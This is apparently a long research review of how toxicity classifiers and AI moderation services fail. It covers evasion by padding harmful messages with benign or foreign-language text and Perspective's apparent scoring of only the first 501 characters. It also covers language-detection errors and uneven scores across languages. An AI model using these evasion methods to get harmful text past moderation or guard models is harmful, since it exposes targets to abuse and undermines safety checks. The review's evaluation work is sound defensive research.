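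Perspective can return scores for individual spans of text as well as a summary score for the whole comment, according to Google's technical reference for the service, *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*. Many researchers ignore the span scores. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of how often language models produce toxic text, used only the summary score and called this "standard practice".

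### Does it matter where the words are?

Berezin and colleagues found that padding worked better after an insult than before it. This is weak evidence that the end of a text affects the score more, because the difference was small and the insults were very short.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Something wrong in text moderation API*, describes a far larger effect. The writer submitted another user's forum reply to the moderation service and got a score of 0.08 for sexual content. Without its last six words, the reply scored 0.65. Adding one unrelated noun to the shortened reply raised the score to 0.91, while adding three academic-sounding words instead lowered it to about 0.08. The writer suspected that the service calculates its score from the network's state after the last word.

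That is plausible because some language models process text from left to right. Only the final position then has information about everything before it, so a classifier built on such a model would normally take its score from there. But the post is an anecdote about one text and an unidentified version of the service. The writer didn't try similar changes at the beginning or in the middle, which might have moved the score just as much.

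The end of a text may also wrongly raise its toxicity score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) warns that cutting text after a fixed number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) can split a longer word and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word.

### Perspective's first 501 characters

In *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings (2023) found the clearest case of truncation while studying what music people shared on Hack Forums, a large English-language cybercrime forum, and whether the lyrics glamorized crime. They collected 1,888 posts containing lyrics and scored them with Perspective. To check the scores, two annotators read 120 posts that had scored below 0.75, without seeing the scores, and labeled 52 insulting.

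One insulting post scored only 0.18, although its lyrics were full of swear words. The post began with a few mild remarks about the performers. When Talas and Hutchings deleted these remarks, the score rose to 0.63. Putting the same remarks in front of the other posts in the sample lowered their scores too.

The researchers then repeated the test with text unrelated to music, an English translation of the "Lorem ipsum" passage that designers use as filler. Perspective gave the passage alone a score of 0.09. They put 200, 400, 500 and 501 characters of it in front of every post. The scores fell as the filler got longer, and at 501 characters every post received the same score as the filler alone. Any other text of at least 501 characters also determined the score by itself, regardless of what followed. For example, with 501 blank spaces in front, every post scored 0.14.

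The identical scores mean that Perspective wasn't processing the posts at all. If the filler had only diluted them, a vicious post and a pleasant one would still have scored at least slightly differently behind the same filler. The results for shorter fillers are harder to interpret because the average post was 1,054 characters long. Putting 200 characters in front of a post that long adds harmless text to the part Perspective processes and also pushes 200 characters of the post out of that part, so dilution and truncation both contribute to the drop.

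The blank spaces also show the lean from the toy calculation in a real classifier. Perspective gave them a score of 0.14, well below 0.5, so neutral padding could in principle bring a harmful message's score below a threshold of 0.5 without any positive words. The filler passage scored slightly lower, at 0.09, which may mean that Perspective treated ordinary prose as mild evidence of harmlessness.

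Customers had no easy way to notice the limit. Perspective's documentation listed a maximum of 20 kilobytes of text, roughly 20,000 characters in English, and the service returned an error above that size. All the test requests were under 4 kilobytes. The response also listed the span of text the score covered, and it gave that span as the whole post.

Talas and Hutchings found no public mention of the problem and sent a bug report to the Perspective team, but they mention no reply. Hartmann and colleagues restated the finding in 2026, citing the 2023 paper without rerunning the test. There is no published evidence that Jigsaw fixed the limit, and no recent test showing that it remains.

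The cause may be the size of the model's input. Lees and colleagues trained their model on sequences of at most 512 bytes, and an English letter takes one byte, so 501 characters plus a short marker would nearly reach that limit. Neither they nor Talas and Hutchings make this connection. Perspective also still used an older model for English when Lees and colleagues wrote in early 2022, although they planned to switch it to the new one. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of moderation tools on German newspaper comments, describes the new model as Perspective's current generation. If the limit is in bytes, Perspective would process only about the first 250 letters of a Russian text or 170 characters of a Chinese one, because Russian letters take two bytes each and most Chinese characters take three. Talas and Hutchings tested only English, so their results don't show whether this happens.

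A 501-character limit does little harm on a site where comments are short or keep the same tone throughout, but it matters more to researchers who score long documents. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* shortened its texts to 20 kilobytes, the documented maximum, and used a single score for each. If the 501-character limit applied at the time, those scores describe only the first few sentences of each text.

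*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) may have run into the same limit without identifying it. The paper scored ten documents of under 10,000 characters in three ways: whole, in pieces of 2,000 characters, and in pieces of 5,000, averaging the scores of the pieces. The three methods gave different results. Truncation would produce such differences, because Perspective would read the start of each piece instead of only the start of the document. But a classifier that read every word could also score a whole document differently from the average of its parts.

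### Input limits on other services

Length limits on other services vary widely, and some providers say little about how they handle long texts. Microsoft's *Text Operations* gives a maximum of 10,000 characters per request for Azure AI Content Safety. Amazon's limit is one kilobyte, or about 1,000 characters of English text. Sites must shorten or split longer texts before sending them to these services.

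OpenAI's moderation guide gives a size limit for images but none for text. The only limit on the *omni-moderation* page is on how many tokens a customer can submit per minute, from 10,000 on the free tier to 500,000 on the highest. OpenAI doesn't explain on either page whether the model processes a long text whole, splits it or ignores part of it.

In an April 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a user recalled that earlier documentation described the service as splitting long texts into chunks and reporting the highest score. If so, harmless text could lower a harmful sentence's score only if both were in the same chunk. That user had submitted 2.5 million tokens without an error, but another user got an error for a text cut to 6,000 characters and none for the same text cut to 5,999. The error message cited a limit on tokens per minute,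 which the second user considered misleading. These reports concern an older model, and OpenAI's current pages don't confirm that the service still works this way.

Users on GitHub reported that the open classifier Detoxify gives errors on texts longer than 512 units. One found that an earlier fix didn't work for languages such as Mandarin, because a text could be under 512 by Python's count but over it by the classifier's. The operator can at least see from the error that the classifier hasn't scored the text.

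Perspective may not be the only service whose real limit is lower than its documented one. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025) reports a similar problem with an Azure feature that checks whether an AI system's answer agrees with its source material. The documented limit was 7,500 characters, but the result changed from true to false when the input grew from 750 characters to 751, and an error appeared only above 7,500. This is one user's report and doesn't concern toxicity. Testers can still check any moderation service for a similar problem by placing a harmful sentence at different depths in a long harmless text and seeing whether it stops affecting the score.

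### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Researchers had already seen added text mislead language systems in a different task, answering questions about a paragraph. According to Berezin and colleagues, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting material to the end of the paragraph without changing the original text. In one version, they added a sentence written for the purpose. In another, they added a string of words from a small pool of common ones, then kept changing the words and querying the system until its answer changed. Wang and Bansal (2018) later varied the position of the distracting sentence and used a wider range of fake answers.

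Question-answering systems and toxicity classifiers both fail on material that a person would handle easily, because they can't separate the relevant text from the irrelevant. A question-answering system can pick a wrong answer out of the added sentence, whereas added words only shift a toxicity classifier's overall score. Jia and Liang also kept searching until they found words that caused errors, which shows that such words exist. Random padding of the sort that Gröndahl and colleagues used is better evidence of how a classifier responds to added text in general.

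Reading comprehension also has a clear standard of correctness. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a paragraph doesn't change the right answer to a question about it, but it is less obvious that the right toxicity score should also stay the same.

### Would people also find the longer text less toxic?

Harmless text sometimes makes people react less badly to a comment, and then a lower score is correct. Perspective's score is supposed to predict how people would react to the whole comment. "You're an idiot" is less likely to drive someone away if the next sentence is "Sorry, that was unfair, I misread your post." A swear word in four paragraphs of patient advice may bother nobody. People also repeat insults in order to complain about them, and the classifier needs the surrounding text to recognise that. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that automatic scores tended to agree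 better with human ratings when the passages were longer.

An apology can change how a reader understands an insult, but unrelated cheerful words after a threat give its target no reason to feel safer. So it is reasonable to expect the score to stay roughly the same when the added text doesn't change what the harmful words mean to their target.

Some evidence suggests that people look past harmless additions. Talas and Hutchings's annotators read the mild opening remarks as well as the lyrics and still labeled the post insulting, while Perspective gave it 0.18. The readers in Kurita and colleagues' experiment didn't rate altered comments as significantly less toxic than the originals. Neither study tested strings of positive words, and both used readers who had been asked to pay attention. Someone skimming a long comment might miss an insult in the middle. The raters who label training data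 might miss it too, and a classifier could then learn to overlook such insults by correctly matching their labels.

The answer also depends on how a service defines its score. OpenAI's guide defines a score as the model's confidence that the input "contains" content of a certain kind. A message that contains harassment still contains it after someone adds a compliment, so the added text shouldn't change the score unless it shows that the words were never harassment. Perspective's score is defined by the likely effect of the whole comment on a discussion, which friendly text can more reasonably lower. The same drop in score can therefore be a clear error on OpenAI's service but a defensible prediction on Perspective.

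## What happens when a service cannot tell which language it is reading?

When Berezin and colleagues added foreign words to an English insult, Perspective returned an error instead of a score because language identification failed. This automatic step decides which language a text is in, and some services need it to choose a model or a set of rules. If it fails, the customer may get an error, which is easy to notice, or a wrong score that looks normal.

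### How software identifies a language

A common method compares short runs of characters, called n-grams. English text often contains "the" and "ing", for example, while German text often contains "sch" and "ein". Babel Street's *Text Analytics Endpoints*, the manual for a commercial text-analysis product, describes a typical procedure:

1. The software stores a profile of n-grams for each language, with 5,000 or 10,000 of them by default, depending on how computers encode the script.
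2. When a text arrives, the software builds a similar profile from it.
3. It measures the distance between that profile and each stored one, and lists the languages from nearest to farthest.

This works well on a page of ordinary prose, but short texts provide little to compare. "I hate you" has only eight three-character runs, counting spaces. Babel Street's product switches to a different method for texts of 140 characters or fewer and returns "Unknown" if it can't identify the language. Misspellings make the problem worse by replacing common runs of letters with rare ones.

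A service may also misidentify romanised text, which uses the Latin alphabet for a language normally written in another script. Hindi typed in Latin letters shares no letters with a profile built from Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, so the nearest profile may belong to an unrelated language that uses Latin letters. Developers can avoid this by treating the romanised form as a separate language, as Perspective does for Hinglish, a mix of English and romanised Hindi.

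Many detectors must assign one language even to mixed text, which may have no single right answer. Microsoft's general language-detection feature, for instance, reports one language code per document. If someone adds 60 characters of German to a 10-character English insult, "German" is a fair label for the whole document, but a German-only model may not recognise the insult.

### How the main services handle language

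The table summarises the vendors' documentation, including Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* and Google Cloud's *Language Support*.

| Service | How it learns the language | Supported languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Customer can declare it; otherwise automatic | 18 | Error |
| OpenAI moderation | No language setting | No list in the guide | Guide doesn't say |
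| Azure AI Content Safety | Automatic | 8 specially trained | Can work, but quality may vary |
| Amazon Comprehend | Customer must declare it | English | Error |
| Google Cloud text moderation | Customer can declare it; otherwise automatic | 14 | May return scores, marked as unsupported |

Jigsaw lists eleven European languages for Perspective (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, Polish, Czech and Russian) and seven others (Arabic, Hindi, Hinglish, Indonesian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean). Google Cloud lists the same languages except Czech, Hinglish, Polish and Swedish, and describes its support for five of the remaining languages as limited for some types of text. Azure's eight languages are Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

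According to the March 2020 version of Google's technical specification, Perspective lets customers declare one or more languages. If they declare none, Perspective tries to detect the language and returns an error if it can't. It also returns an error if any declared or detected language is unsupported. When detection succeeds, Perspective chooses the model that scores the comment based on the most likely language. Errors logged by forum software include the code for Latin, which Perspective doesn't support, and "und", for undetermined.

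OpenAI's guide describes no language field in the results, so a developer can't tell from a response whether the model identified the language. It may not need to, because a language model trained on many languages can process a text without first identifying its language. That would remove one source of errors, but the model could still misinterpret the text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) mentions a test in 40 languages, which gives developers some idea of the model's range.

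Azure customers don't need to declare a language either. Microsoft says the service detects it automatically. In *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) says Microsoft trained the model on more than 100 languages and that it can understand several in one text. Zarfati's example is a sentence that begins in English and ends in French. The service rated it 4 for violence on a scale from 0 to 6. But the English part already describes twisting someone's arm and punching them in the face, so a model that ignored the French could have given the same rating. Zarfati doesn't give a score for the English part alone.

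Amazon Comprehend's request format accepts twelve language codes, although its toxicity detector supports only English. AWS lists an error for unsupported languages but doesn't say whether the service checks the language declared in the request against the text. If the service doesn't check, a Spanish comment declared as English would get a score.

Amazon also sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications. Its Standard tier supports up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Developers can act on this warning only if they know which languages their users write in.

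### An error or a wrong score

Berezin and colleagues report Perspective's error in one sentence and attribute it to failed language detection. They don't say which language pairs they tried or how many messages failed. Their examples of mixed messages combine English with Russian, Turkish or Spanish. Perspective doesn't support Turkish, so that mixture could have caused an error even if detection had worked. According to Google's specification, declaring English in the request should have avoided the detection error, but they don't mention doing this.

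When a service returns an error, the customer at least knows that something went wrong. The site's software can count errors, keep the affected comments and send them to a person. But a wrong score looks like any other, so if an insult scores 0.28 because the service used a model for the wrong language, the site will treat it like a harmless comment with the same score.

Perspective can choose the wrong model for a comment that mixes languages. If its detector returns only German for an English insult followed by German words, Perspective selects its German model. The response lists the detected languages, so a site's software could check for the mismatch. No published test shows how often Perspective makes this mistake.

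Google Cloud's text moderation service offers a compromise between returning an error and returning an unexplained score. According to Google Cloud's *ModerateTextResponse*, each response gives the language and indicates whether Google officially supports it. A site can then accept scores for supported languages and send the rest to moderators. But this works only if the service identifies the language correctly. If it mistook romanised Hindi for Indonesian, it would report a supported language, and the site would accept the score.

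*Automated Language detection*, from Sightengine, another moderation company, describes a service that uses the detected language to choose which moderation rules to apply. The service doesn't include that language in its response, which makes the detection harder to check. Sightengine recommends declaring the language, or at least giving the detector a short list of possibilities.

### Padding in another language

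Cross-lingual padding is benign text in a different language from the harmful message. Berezin and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's two models by adding French or German words to an English insult.

| Added words | Stable, German | Stable, French | Latest, German | Latest, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 1 | 0.848 | 0.793 | 0.981 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
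| 4 | 0.344 | 0.594 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.318 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.208 | 0.573 | 0.555 | 0.592 |
| 9 | 0.283 | 0.424 | 0.489 | 0.579 |

Adding German words to the insult brought the stable model's score below 0.5 after four words and the latest model's only after nine. With nine French words, the latest model still scored the insult at 0.579, so a site would have caught it with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. The first added word raised the latest model's score in both languages.

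French and German padding seems to have affected the latest model much more than English padding did. Its score was still 0.847 with ten English words, but it was 0.579 with nine French words and 0.489 with nine German words. For the stable model, nine French words had about the same effect as ten English words. These comparisons are rough because the two tests may have used different insults.

The researchers also tested open classifiers, including some designed for a single language. In the table, the insult's language comes first and the padding's language second.

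| Classifier | Languages | 0 words | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | English + Turkish | 0.971 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.541 | 0.731 | 0.455 |
| Detoxify | English + Russian | 0.971 | 0.717 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.456 | 0.369 |
| Detoxify | English + Spanish | 0.971 | 0.687 | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.539 | 0.384 |
| ELECTRA | English + Spanish | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.471 | 0.340 | 0.216 | 0.186 |
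| Multilingual MuRIL | English + Spanish | 0.737 | 0.454 | 0.590 | 0.574 | 0.579 | 0.236 |
| Skolkovo | Russian + English | 0.814 | 0.290 | 0.754 | 0.707 | 0.749 | 0.467 |
| RuBERT | Russian + English | 0.689 | 0.141 | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.527 | 0.356 |
| RuBERT | Russian + Spanish | 0.689 | 0.186 | 0.259 | 0.349 | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| RuBERT | Russian + French | 0.689 | 0.288 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.196 | 0.226 |
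| RuBERT | Russian + German | 0.689 | 0.247 | 0.296 | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.290 |

All ten scores ended below 0.5, but several rose sharply along the way. Skolkovo's score fell to 0.290 after two English words and rose to 0.754 after a third. RuBERT's score with English padding rose from 0.131 after four words to 0.527 after six. At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers would have missed the insult, then flagged it again with more padding.

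On these classifiers, foreign padding often lowered the score less than padding in the insult's language. Skolkovo's score was 0.005 with nine Russian words and 0.467 with nine English words. RuBERT's score fell to 0.052 with Russian words and no lower than 0.109 with nine foreign ones. A classifier trained on Russian comments may not have learned that cheerful English words are typical of harmless comments, so those words only dilute the insult. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the results for OpenAI's latest model suggest the opposite.

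The lower scores are also harder to defend as predictions of readers' opinions, because a reader who knows no German can't take German words as a sign that the insult is a joke. The researchers say ChatGPT was also susceptible to added foreign-language text, but they published no scores for it.

### Tests on code-switched and romanised text

Bilingual people often mix languages, which linguists call code-switching, and many do so with no intention of misleading anyone. A classifier that handles code-switching badly can let abuse through or wrongly flag ordinary conversation.

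Lees and colleagues tested Perspective on real comments that mixed languages, which they identified by using a language detector to find comments with at least a quarter of the text in each of two or more languages. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The existing version of Perspective scored 0.752 on mixed comments from a public Jigsaw competition and 0.716 on mixed comments from Perspective's own traffic. The larger version of the new multilingual model scored 0.945 and 0.902 on the same two sets.

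The older version of Perspective used a separate model for each supported language. The researchers had to identify the main language of each comment and choose the matching model, or the English one if Perspective didn't support that language. Some of the gap therefore comes from unsupported languages rather than from mixing languages. On the full competition dataset, excluding Turkish, the older version scored 0.877.

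The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The researchers selected comments with a language detector, so the test excludes mixed-language comments that the detector took for a single language. The comments it includes are mostly in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

Jigsaw deployed the new model for ten languages in December 2021, but a 2023 paper by Berezin and colleagues still reported an error on mixed text. A better model can't prevent such an error if the service rejects the comment before scoring it.

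Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) say in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that error rates on mixed-language text are largely unmeasured. Their own tests cover romanised Hindi, which changes the script but does not necessarily mix languages. They tested five open systems on hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and on harmless texts that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quote and reject it.

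| System | Hate missed, English | Hate missed, romanised Hindi | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 60.7% | 100% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 18.6% | 51.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% | 72.1% | 41.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6% | 77.1% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 40.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |

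The word list flagged nothing in romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari. The last three systems, which are guard models, all had an AUC of 0.54 on romanised Hindi, so they could barely distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones, although PolyGuard's training languages include Hindi. Native speakers labeled the same texts with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of 0.92, so the meaning was clear enough to people.

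Sabadin and colleagues didn't test the same texts in Devanagari, so their results can't show whether the script caused the problem or the models are weak in Hindi generally. The guard models also did poorly in Arabic, which the test presented in its normal script. These models are built to check requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech in posts. The team includes employees of Tuteliq, a company that builds safety-detection systems, but didn't test Tuteliq's products or any other commercial service.

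### What a website can do with an unscored comment

In a hypothetical example, a site receives one million comments, and its moderation service returns an error for 2% of them, or 20,000. If 5% of those are toxic, the site has no score for 1,000 toxic comments and 19,000 harmless ones.

The site could publish them all, which avoids delaying the 19,000 harmless comments but lets all 1,000 toxic ones through. This can also happen by accident if the software treats a missing score as zero. The 5% may also grow, because people who learn that mixed-language comments skip the check have a reason to write more of them.

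If the site holds the comments, its moderators have 20,000 more to read, and 19 out of every 20 are harmless. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes about 167 hours. The delay would mostly affect people who mix languages, write in a romanised script or post very short comments. The moderators also need to understand the languages involved.

With Perspective, the site can resubmit each comment and declare a language. Suppose this produces a score for every comment, and the classifier flags 600 of the toxic comments and 400 of the harmless ones. Moderators now review 1,000 comments instead of 20,000, but the other 400 toxic comments are published with scores that look normal, and the site no longer sees an error for them. The site can limit the damage by recording which comments first returned an error and having moderators check a sample of those that passed.

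Another option is to translate the comments into a language the classifier handles well, but translation software may also have to identify the original language first.

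## Does the same content get the same score in different languages?

The same content often gets different scores in different languages. Perspective's median score for German tweets was 0.085 higher than for machine translations of the same tweets into English. It scored a short English sentence at 0.97 with an English swear word, but at 0.10 with the Hindi equivalent. Two guard models released in 2025 separate hateful from harmless statements fairly well in nine languages, but hardly better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Not every difference in scores is an error, because a translation can be milder or harsher than the original and readers in different countries object to different things.

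### How one model learns many languages

A provider can train a separate classifier for each language, as Jigsaw did at first, or one classifier for all of them. A shared classifier usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a network to fill in hidden parts of a huge amount of unlabeled text in many languages. The network tends to develop similar internal representations for words with similar meanings, whatever their language. The developers then train it on comments that people have labeled for toxicity. Most of these are usually in English, so the network has to apply what it learns from them to other languages. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, conclude that this transfer helps languages with few labeled comments, but that performance remains uneven across scripts, dialects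 and languages with little pretraining text.

Most models divide text into units using a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, which the developers choose before training according to how often each occurs in a collection of text. A common English word is usually one unit, while a word from a language with less text in the collection may be split into several fragments that mean little by themselves. Misspellings and mixed scripts cause the same problem.

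The alternative is to work with characters or bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they can encode any text in any script, so no word is missing from the vocabulary. But a sentence contains many more bytes than words, and longer inputs take more computation.

Jigsaw's 2022 model uses a design called Charformer to reduce that computation. At each position, the network scores blocks of one to four bytes and mixes them in proportion to their scores. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence. The network learns during training which blocks are useful, so it doesn't need a preset vocabulary.

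### Jigsaw's results in 2022

Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on an equal mix of two collections. One held about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mostly from online forums, including some that customers had sent to Perspective. The other was mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, which they sampled equally across the languages they wanted to cover. They then trained it on about 38 million labeled records in 18 languages, heavily weighted towards English.

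The test used 1.3 million labeled comments, spread roughly evenly over 12 languages. The table shows the AUC for each language; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Jigsaw had pretrained the BERT model on forum comments, and mT5 is a multilingual language model from Google. Both models have fixed vocabularies.

| Language | BERT | mT5 | Charformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
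| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Hinglish | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Polish | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.888 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.819 |

Charformer beat BERT in every language except English, with the largest gain in Japanese. Byte input probably explains only a small part of the improvement, because mT5, which uses a fixed vocabulary, also did much better than BERT. Charformer averaged 0.919, and mT5, which is about the same size, averaged 0.906.

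The model still handled some words poorly in particular languages. The researchers had native speakers write sentence templates, then filled them with words for different groups of people. With the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the model was no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences containing it (AUC of 0.5 or lower).

AUC compares comments only with others in the same language, so a score of 0.7 can mean different things in two languages even if both have a high AUC. If every score in one language rose by 0.1, the order of the comments and the AUC would stay the same, but more comments would cross any fixed threshold. Something like this seems to have happened in German, which wasn't among the 12 languages in the test.

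### Why German tweets scored higher

Nogara and colleagues compared Perspective's German scores with its scores for other languages on three collections:

- 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries, posted between 2018 and 2021. About 733,000 came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.
- 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted between November 2020 and June 2021.
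- Summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both English and German, plus random summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

These are the median scores for the tweets:

| Comparison | German | Other |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking countries and the other eight | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| German and Italian vaccine tweets | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| German and Italian users' average scores | 0.212 | 0.048 |
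| German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The first three rows don't prove that Perspective was wrong, because Germans might have argued about vaccines more angrily than Italians did. To check, the researchers translated the tweets with Argos Translate, a free program, and scored them again. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference in score between a tweet and its English translation was 0.085. The difference between the Italian and English versions was almost zero (the paper gives 0.01 in one place and −0.006 in another). The researchers also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into German and English, and report similar results without giving figures.

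German Wikipedia summaries also scored significantly higher than English ones. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, so no site would have removed the text, but the difference is unlikely to reflect national habits of rudeness, which rarely show up in encyclopedia articles.

The distribution of the German scores is the best evidence of a fault. More than 10% of the scores Perspective gave to tweets from the German-speaking countries were the same few values, identical to eight decimal places. Tweets from the other countries showed no such pattern. A real difference in rudeness wouldn't explain why so many different tweets got exactly the same score. Letters such as ä and ö weren't the cause, because German tweets without them had the same repeated scores and Swedish tweets, which also use them, didn't. The researchers also trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words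 whether it would get one of the repeated scores, and neither did better than chance.

It isn't clear which model produced these scores. Nogara and colleagues blame Perspective's multilingual model, but in early 2022 Lees and colleagues listed German among the languages that Jigsaw had not yet moved to Charformer. Nogara and colleagues scored the random tweets in September 2022 and the other texts in late 2023, and Jigsaw may have switched German before, between or after those dates. An older German model could be responsible, because Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had used Charformer since December 2021 and the Wikipedia summaries in those languages had no repeated scores. Hartmann and colleagues include the German scores in the biases that outsiders could measure but not explain, because Jigsaw never documented who labeled the training data or how.

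### How many more German tweets a site would remove

A gap of 0.085 can have a large effect, depending on the threshold. Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that deletes every tweet above a chosen score. At a threshold of 0.7, it would delete ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median increase was about 430% for tweets and 410% for users. They describe this as "more than four times" as many, although an increase of 430% would be more than five times as many.

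The median gap can't explain a tenfold difference at 0.7, since few tweets score just below that threshold in any language. Some tweets with high German scores must have had much lower English ones. The paper reports a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its German and English scores, and concludes that Perspective's bias is worse for more toxic tweets. But most of the English scores are close to zero, so the gap is usually almost equal to the German score, and the two would be strongly correlated whatever the cause.

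The simulation also doesn't measure wrongful deletions. Nobody judged whether the extra German tweets were toxic, and some may have been abusive tweets that the translation made milder. But the simulation does show that a site with one threshold for all languages would have treated German speakers very differently.

### An abusive Hindi word

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found the opposite error. They gave Perspective two English sentences that differed only in the swear word. The sentence with an English swear word scored 0.97, while the one with a Hindi word of the same meaning, written in Latin letters, scored 0.10, low enough for almost any site to publish it.

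This tests one Hindi word in an English sentence, not Hindi text. It also predates Perspective's support for Hindi and Hinglish, which Jigsaw added in December 2021. But Indians often use such words when they write in English, so the problem would have come up regularly on a site with Indian users.

For broader evidence, the researchers collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and looked for words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They put each word into 33 template sentences, recorded how the scores changed, and grouped words with similar effects. They recruited 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were.

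In India, one group of words, including "muslim" and "feminist", raised Perspective's scores for otherwise mild sentences. Indian raters found these words no more offensive than a group of words that hardly affected the score. They did object to a third group, which included local slurs that raised the score only slightly. Perspective was therefore too strict or too lenient with people from the same country, depending on which words they used.

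### Five languages before and after translation

Roy, Suresh and colleagues tested Perspective on labeled Wikipedia comments in five languages, then on English translations of them by Google's translation service (*Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*). The table gives the share of toxic comments that Perspective flagged in the original language. The other columns are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall.

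| Language | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged, original | All comments flagged, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 48% | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| Italian | 55% | 4% | 18% | 27% |
| Spanish | 56% | 4% | 27% | 36% |
| Russian | 38% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 99% | 54% | 64% | 26% |

Portuguese is the clear exception, because Perspective caught nearly all of the toxic comments but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In Russian it rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed most of the toxic ones. Roy and colleagues interpret the many missed comments as a sign that Perspective is quicker than people to call something toxic. The opposite is true for every language but Portuguese, because a classifier that misses half of the toxic comments and rarely flags a harmless one is slower to call a comment toxic than the people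 who labeled them.

Such differences can mislead research that compares countries. Hoseini and colleagues, cited by Nogara and colleagues, used Perspective to score Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found the German and Portuguese ones more toxic than the English ones. Perspective seems to have scored both languages too high, so part of that finding may be measurement error.

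### Language models as judges in 28 languages

General language models might do better, since they have processed more text in more languages. In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models, including Llama Guard, as well as Azure AI Content Safety. They started with 1,000 English prompts, each the first part of a sentence from Reddit. Some prompts were openly toxic, and others came from sentences that only became toxic later. Professional translators adapted the prompts to 27 other languages, replacing American references with local ones where necessary. For most languages, the team also added 50 to 100 prompts that touched on local sensitivities without swearing and were hard to translate into English. Three annotators per language then rated each text for overall toxicity and seven kinds of harm.

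A list of toxic words, translated for each language, flagged an average of 24% of the toxic prompts, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. Every language model agreed with the annotators more often than that. But a model can often match the annotators just by repeating the most common rating, so the researchers calculated weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

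Llama Guard's labels had matched the annotators' most often of the ten language models, but it came second to last on kappa. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, came first, though its kappa was still 0.22 below the annotators' average agreement with one another (0.62). All the models were better at detecting violence, sexual content and insults than bias or microaggressions, such as asking members of a minority where they are "really" from.

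Gemma 2B, a small Google model, flagged up to 40% of the harmless texts as harmful, while Llama Guard and Azure almost never did. Llama Guard also largely failed to detect toxicity and insults, so its low rate of false alarms is weak evidence that it classifies well. Azure's results cover only four of the eight categories.

Every model agreed less with the annotators in languages with less text online, by up to about 10%. The paper reports this as averages for three groups of languages, which could hide a very poor result in one language. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang and Roth, 2024) tested guard models on seven datasets in more than ten languages and concluded that the models were still ineffective at handling multilingual toxicity.

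### Guard models in eleven languages
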